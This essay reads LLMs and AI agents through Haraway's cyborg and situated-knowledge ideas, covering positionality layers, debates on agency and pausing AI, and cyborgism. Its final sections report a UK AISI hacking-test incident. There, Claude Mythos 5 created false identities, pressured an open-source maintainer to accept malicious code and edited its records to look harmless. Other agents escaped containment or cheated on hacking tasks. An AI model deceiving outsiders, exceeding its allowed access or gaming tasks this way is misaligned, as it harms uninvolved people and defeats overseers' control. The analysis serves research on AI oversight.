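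Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer "positionality", a term from feminist theory and social research for where someone sees and speaks from. Companies tend to present their models as speaking from nowhere, which is Haraway's god trick. Neuman suggests that the models speak from everywhere, since they contain so many social identities. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model speaks from "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address".

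They deny that a model is a person with a point of view or an accountable speaker, because it has no life to draw on and nobody can hold it to what it asserts. But people treat its output as speech and often believe it more than they should, which is a reason to find out where the output comes from. They also raise the objection that their proposal takes a concept marginalized people developed for themselves and applies it to corporate machinery. They reply that they use the concept to criticize that machinery's undeserved credibility.

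They distinguish five layers above the whole world of texts: the corpus, the tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that users usually cannot see), the application, and the live conversation. At each layer, they separate the makers' own position, the position the makers intend the system to take, and the one it takes in practice. For example, the builders of C4, a large collection of web text, intended to filter out harmful content, but in practice the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Later layers often hide such problems without removing them, and material from earlier layers can still reappear, as when a chatbot repeats satire as fact.

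### One answer, layer by layer

Suppose a warehouse worker opens the staff app and asks its chatbot whether to join the union. The chatbot replies that this is a personal choice, that unions can negotiate over pay but charge dues and may reduce flexibility, and that the human resources department is always happy to talk. This example is invented, but the layers come from Murray-Rust and colleagues.

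| Layer | Material side | Meaning side | Possible trace in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Stored web pages and scanned books; chips and electricity for training | Labour law, union leaflets, employers' advice; rules about what to filter out | The familiar list of pros and cons |
| Tuning | Paid annotators at their screens | Ratings of rival replies; a written account of good behaviour | "A personal choice" |
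| System prompt | The employer's product team; a server that feeds in the same text each time | The persona of a friendly staff assistant; instructions on sensitive topics | The offer to talk to human resources |
| Application | The worker's phone, the network, a store of company documents | One confident voice; the staff handbook as a source | The word "flexibility" |
| Conversation | The worker's time; data-centre chips that compute this reply | The wording of the question and any earlier messages | Advice to one person, not to a workforce |

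Some of a language model's material side is easy to overlook because users don't see it. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention that Anthropic destroyed books to scan them, and that annotators in Kenya rated responses for a dollar an hour. The phone is also easy to overlook, because it is so familiar. *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (2025) points out that ChatGPT arrived as an app on devices people had used for years.

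The division into three positions helps here. The employer has an interest in the worker's decision. Its product team may sincerely intend the assistant to be neutral. In practice, the assistant directs a worker who may have a grievance to management. Every statement in its reply could be accurate, and the reply would probably pass a test that rewards balance.

The last column of the table is guesswork until somebody tests it. An investigator could ask the question again without the system prompt, then without the handbook, and then on the untuned model. Outsiders usually can't do all of this, because companies rarely publish their system prompts and many do not release the untuned model.

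The trace also shows that the material parts matter in different ways. The annotators' judgements change the weights, so an account of the chatbot's manners that leaves them out is incomplete. Cooling water is necessary too, but a data centre with a different water supply could produce the same sentences. The strong claim that matter and meaning cannot be described separately therefore fits the annotators much better than the water. Water is still relevant to Haraway's question of who gains and who loses. *Chat Token Vector*, a symposium announcement from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, criticises the way people see "AI" instead of the data centres, cables, investors and workers that make it possible.

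### Does a cyborg suit a system made of text?

In *Machine, organism and language*, Pasquinelli (2026) sees current AI as joining all three. He observes that philosophers of science have often studied how ideas of machine and organism mixed, but have left language aside. He places Haraway's cyborg in that history of machine and organism. LLMs also belong to a history of machine and language, which runs from the telegraph through Alan Turing's theoretical machine to Claude Shannon's information theory. Morse code turned language into signals. Shannon then measured how predictable printed English is, drawing on Andrey Markov's count of 20,000 letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Neural networks came partly from the history of machine and organism, because Frank Rosenblatt designed their prototype, the Perceptron, with the brain's capacity to organize itself in mind.

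This is a good objection to the cyborg as a picture of an LLM. A hybrid of machine and organism suggests a body with a device attached, not something made mainly from other people's writing. The objection does less damage to Haraway's wider work, in which she calls writing a cyborg technology and uses a poem to explain the material-semiotic actor. People who filter data, annotators and product teams help shape a chatbot's answer, much as editors and printers help shape a poem. Her "apparatus of bodily production" therefore fits an LLM better than the cyborg does.

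Pasquinelli argues that AI automates patterns of human cooperation and the division of labour, which language and culture preserve. On this view, an LLM is more a model of society than an imitation brain. This explains why a chatbot can reproduce the conventions of a personnel department. It does little to explain why two chatbots with similar training text would answer the worker differently, so the layers are needed as well.

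### What an audit would miss, and what could prove the reading wrong

An ordinary audit could cover most of the table. Auditors already document datasets, investigate annotators' pay and test finished products, and Murray-Rust and colleagues use such studies to fill much of their scheme. They also give a reason to read the results together. An audit of the corpus might find plenty of union leaflets, and an audit of the app might find no false statements, without either revealing that the system prompt turned a question about collective bargaining into a private matter for human resources. In the wider reading, the neutral tone also needs explaining. A thorough auditor could do both without having read Haraway, but the wider reading helps auditors know what to look for.

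In *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models*, Agirdag makes a related criticism of social theory. He argues that Actor-Network Theory and similar traditions had relevant ideas about non-human agency, but that these ideas rarely shaped design in recent work on LLMs. A theory can be true without helping engineers, but it would be more convincing if they could use it to predict the effect of changing a layer in a model.

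Two comparisons would test the claim about positions. If developers replaced one group of annotators with another of very different views, and the model's answers stayed the same, the annotators' position would explain little. The makers' position would also explain little if companies with different aims and training data kept producing models whose answers expressed the same opinions.

The evidence is mixed. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90 per cent of the variation in answers to a political-compass test. If that holds generally, much of the position comes from the prompt and the conversation, and speaking of where "the model" stands is misleading. But they also cite studies in which a model's own position persisted after it was told to adopt a persona, which suggests that the lower layers have some stable effect. Experiments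 that vary one layer at a time could show how large that effect is. The claim that agency belongs to the whole assemblage leads to no comparable prediction, and it is hard to think of a chatbot answer that would count against it.

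## Does the cyborg clarify who acts and who is in control when AI agents act?

A chatbot can advise someone to send an email or change software, but an AI agent can do these things itself. This raises a question of control, which is whether people can foresee, limit and stop what the system does. It also raises a question of power, which is which people and firms decide what the system is for, and who gains or suffers from it. Answering one question does not answer the other. A surveillance system that always obeyed the police would pose no problem of control for them, but a serious problem of power for the people it watched. A company could own every part of an agent and still fail to foresee what it did. When Haraway asks who gains from the mixture of human and machine, she is asking about power, but some of her readers treat the answer as if it also dealt with control.

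The word "cyborg" began as a term about control. *An anthropological understanding of artificial intelligence transformations in civic and domestic life* (Wells and Vanderveen, 2026) traces it to a 1960 article by Clynes and Kline, who coined it for an astronaut with added devices that would help the body regulate itself in space. The devices were to work "without the benefit of consciousness", so the astronaut would not have to attend to them. "Cybernetics" comes from the Greek for someone who steers a ship, and Norbert Wiener used it for systems that correct their course through feedback until they reach a goal. For Clynes and Kline, the goal was obviously the astronaut's survival. Haraway kept the word and asked whose goals such machinery serves. With an AI agent, a person usually sets the goal and the software chooses the steps, so it is not obvious who acts or who is in control.

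### Tool or collaborator?

Wells and Vanderveen conclude that AI is "a tool that augments human agency". They approve of the American Medical Association's phrase "augmented intelligence" and attribute all the intelligence to the people who use the software. One of their examples is a cook who searches for a recipe, changes the query to suit the ingredients in the kitchen and adjusts the settings on a "smart" appliance. The cook reads and corrects each result, which is steering in Wiener's sense. Wells and Vanderveen worry mostly about the powerful interests that build AI tools behind closed doors and use them to enforce rules on other people.

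The essay, submitted in October 2023, says that the self-determining AIs of William Gibson's science fiction will probably never exist. AI agents now work through many steps without anyone reading each result. "Tool" may still be the right word for deciding who should explain what went wrong, but it doesn't show how much a person controlled what the agent did.

Matthews also starts from Haraway, but rejects describing AI as something people use and calls it a collaborator. The two essays agree that people build inequality into AI, and that it matters who owns the systems and who has no say in them. They disagree about what the machine contributes, and Haraway's cyborg can't settle that because each essay can cite it in support.

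### Matthews's case against a pause

Matthews begins with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in software and build the tools to exploit them. For Matthews, the urgent questions about such a model are who owns it, governs it and profits from it, which are political rather than technical questions. People decide what to build, where to put the computers and whom to exploit. Matthews also holds that agency is always distributed, and so treats AI as a "collaborative entity, not an agent of harm". On this view, calls to pause or stop AI rest on a false opposition between humans and machines, and they come too late because the world has passed a point of no return.

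The last step needs premises that Haraway doesn't supply. Many firms, consumers and governments helped damage the ozone layer, but an international agreement still phased out most of the chemicals responsible. Distributed agency makes a pause harder to organize, because more parties have to agree, but it doesn't make one impossible.

Matthews does give three reasons: nobody can un-invent AI, nobody can coordinate a global pause while military programmes do not take part, and taking tools away would not protect the people who depend on them. The first and third count against abolishing existing systems, but they have little force against a pause in training more powerful ones, which would leave today's tools available. The second is much stronger, because if armed forces carried on, a pause by companies could leave some of the most dangerous uses untouched. But it is a claim about what governments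 will agree to, and evidence about treaties, inspections and the supply of chips would help to assess it far more than a theory of agency would.

The paper also contains the best evidence against its own description of AI. Matthews reports that the US military used Claude within a targeting system in its campaign against Iran, although Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted use for autonomous weapons. Matthews admits that such systems are the hardest test of the argument that "it's the humans", because they have effects that "outstrip human intention" and leave almost no time for judgement. If this problem of control is real, then knowing who owns the system and who profits from it isn't enough, and it becomes reasonable to discuss slowing deployment.

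Matthews could reply that people chose to install the system and to shorten the time for decisions. This is a fair point about blame, but it would also justify choosing otherwise, which is what supporters of a pause want.

### Agency as something people attribute

Calling a commercial product a collaborator may also lead the public to blame the product and not the firm that sold it, which gives the firm an incentive to encourage talk of agents. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings, not a property that a model has more or less of. The philosophers and computer scientists who measure a model's "increasing agency" are therefore asking the wrong question.

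Timaite and Castelle take their account of agency from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, the right to act and the duty to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

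To show what is missing, they ask whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to reciprocate. They warn that legal personhood for agents would invite "agency washing", in which companies escape liability for their products. They would rather have the state license agents for limited purposes, with someone answerable for each, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars.

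This is a useful correction to the language of collaboration. A human collaborator can lose a job, pay damages or apologize sincerely. Claude can't lose a job or pay damages, and nobody knows whether it could apologize sincerely. If Matthews's collaborator caused harm, the person harmed would need to find a company or a user to hold responsible.

However, Timaite and Castelle's own scheme shows why attribution can't fully explain agency. People decide whom to hold accountable, but they don't decide in the same way whether a program can find a flaw in a bank's software or will stop when told to. If everyone stopped calling such programs agents, the programs would behave as before. Agency in the sense of accountability may depend on social convention, but much of what worries people about agents falls under flexibility.

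### A wraith or a node instead?

Some critics think the cyborg is out of date. O'Gieblyn, in The Yale Review, proposes the wraith instead, a creature that passes through barriers and serves as an uncanny double of a living person. The cyborg shocked people in the 1980s because it visibly joined metal to flesh. With generative AI, she argues, the boundary between organic and synthetic is practically invisible, so there is nothing left to transgress. Her main example is the sexualized deepfake, which creates a double of a woman's body and voice against her will. The labour behind AI is ghostly too, since companies present annotators' work as the machine's own.

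The wraith is a better image of impersonation than the cyborg, and it makes consent central, which the cyborg does not. But Haraway had already contrasted nearly invisible machines with the solid people who make them. AI depends on power stations and a ghost does not, so someone who pictures AI as a wraith could easily forget this infrastructure and the labour that O'Gieblyn wants them to notice.

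O'Gieblyn also points out that feminist responses to AI have relied on regulation, such as laws against deepfakes, which are meant to draw the line between real and fake as clearly as possible. She thinks this conflicts with Haraway's enthusiasm for confusing boundaries. It need not, because Haraway argues in the manifesto for responsibility in constructing boundaries as well as pleasure in confusing them. A law that gives a woman a claim over her own image is a boundary that someone has taken responsibility for.

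Katrina Nicole Matheson, a doctoral candidate in science and technology studies at York University, makes a more basic objection in CASTAC's *The Cyborg is Dead*, an anthropology blog essay written after the 2024 US presidential election. She reads Kamala Harris as a cyborg candidate who combined a relatable woman with a cold prosecutor, and takes her defeat as a sign that the cyborg has failed as a figure. She thinks its deeper fault is that it shares an "algorithmic logic" with militaristic capitalism. Algorithms flatten complicated lives into simple calculations, and she argues that cyborg politics does something similar when it joins people through loose affinities, much as Amazon matches customers with products. She therefore describes AI as "cyborg logic made manifest".

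An election is poor evidence against the cyborg as a philosophical figure, especially as Harris did not run as a cyborg. Haraway also attacked the reduction of everything to a single code, so she shares Matheson's complaint about flattening. And the affinity groups she meant, such as the protesters against the Livermore weapons laboratory, were not accidental clusters of similar consumers. Matheson is more convincing when she doubts that a technology born of militarism will turn against its origins. Haraway says that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful, but she gives no reason to expect this of any particular technology.

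Matheson proposes the "node" instead, a term from Haraway's description of bodies as "material-semiotic generative nodes". Her model is the lymph node, which changes the fluid passing through it and is changed in turn. Agents exchanging messages resemble a lymph node more than they resemble a hybrid body. But Matheson defines "nodality" as the capacity to leave others positively changed, so the term does little to describe two connected agents that make each other more dangerous.

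### A cyborg designed to keep control

On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the word "cyborg" has acquired a meaning closer to the astronaut's. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, the pseudonymous writer janus and Nicholas Kees coined "cyborgism" to mean using language models' general abilities while people stay in charge. A researcher works closely with a model and steers what it generates, instead of handing a whole project to an autonomous agent. Its proponents hoped to speed up AI safety research in particular, but acknowledged that the same methods might speed up AI research in general.

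The proposal presents "cyborg" as its own label for a system with a human in the loop, not as a term taken from Haraway. The two uses have almost opposite aims. Haraway wanted to unsettle the idea of a self-contained person who directs passive material, while Cyborgism tries to keep that person in control. It barely discusses who owns the model, but it addresses control directly, which most writing inspired by Haraway does not.

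It also faces the problem Requarth raised, that writers who use AI may be unable to tell whether their ideas are still their own. When a reader asked how anyone could know that the person was still in control, NicholasKees replied that the whole point was to build systems where "the human remains fully in control". Although NicholasKees said that answering the question seemed critical to doing so, calling the human and the AI a cyborg did not answer it.

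In 2023, participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on cyborgism. The industry has since moved towards the delegation that cyborgism's proponents opposed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI systems, notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision. The institute had particular reason to be concerned about this.

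### What happened in the UK test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organizations on the live internet.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left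 behind.

Much of this supports a distributed account, in which the action belongs to a whole arrangement and not to the model alone. Different people could have changed different parts of it:

| Part of the test | Its state in July 2026 | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open, so that agents could download tools | AISI |
| Filters against misuse | Off, to measure the models' full ability | AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers |
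| Task instructions | Wrong in some runs, so that the task seemed impossible within its limits | AISI |
| Monitoring | General network security, with nothing built to watch the agents live | AISI |
| The model's tendencies | Willing to deceive outsiders to finish the task | Anthropic, through training |
| Review of the code | A person read it and said no | The project's maintainers |

Unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th, when an agent's traffic went through the anonymity network Tor. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several other incidents. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident. Better monitoring could have limited the damage in each case, whatever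 the model's tendencies.

A reader of Haraway would also notice the maintainer of the public software, who carried part of the risk but never agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI and the developers gained knowledge from the test. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An investigation that looked only at the model could miss the maintainer, although a research ethics committee would probably ask about them too.

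The arrangement does not explain everything, because the seven models behaved differently in the same exercise with internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left. Faulty instructions also affected some runs. But AISI reports that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

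The institute then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so this conclusion does not excuse all of its attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

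These results also bear on Timaite and Castelle's criticism that earlier deception researchers told a model to pursue a goal that required deceit, then reported finding a deceiver. They compared this method to the divination that the Azande of Central Africa use to look for a hidden agent behind a misfortune. The criticism partly applies here, because AISI cast its agents as hackers. But nobody told Mythos 5 to invent people or pressure a stranger, and the maintainer received the messages whether or not it had anything like an intention.

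Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Since the setting stayed the same, this suggests that part of the cause lies in the model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference. If it was awareness, the replays may be a poor guide to how the newer models would act outside a test. Newer models are also not always safer. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

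Tests of cheating also suggest that the model affects how an agent acts. In an analysis from July 2026, UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, but that more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. It concluded that developers' training techniques, including those meant to make a model act as intended, substantially affect cheating.

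Cheating on a task is milder than attacking a stranger's software, and a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other. But a buyer choosing between models would need to know how often each one cheats, and a distributed account of agency that doesn't single out the model would omit this. Identifying the model as a cause doesn't shift the blame onto it. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and AISI gave it an open connection to the internet. Each can be answerable for its own decision, even though neither told the agent to create the fake accounts.
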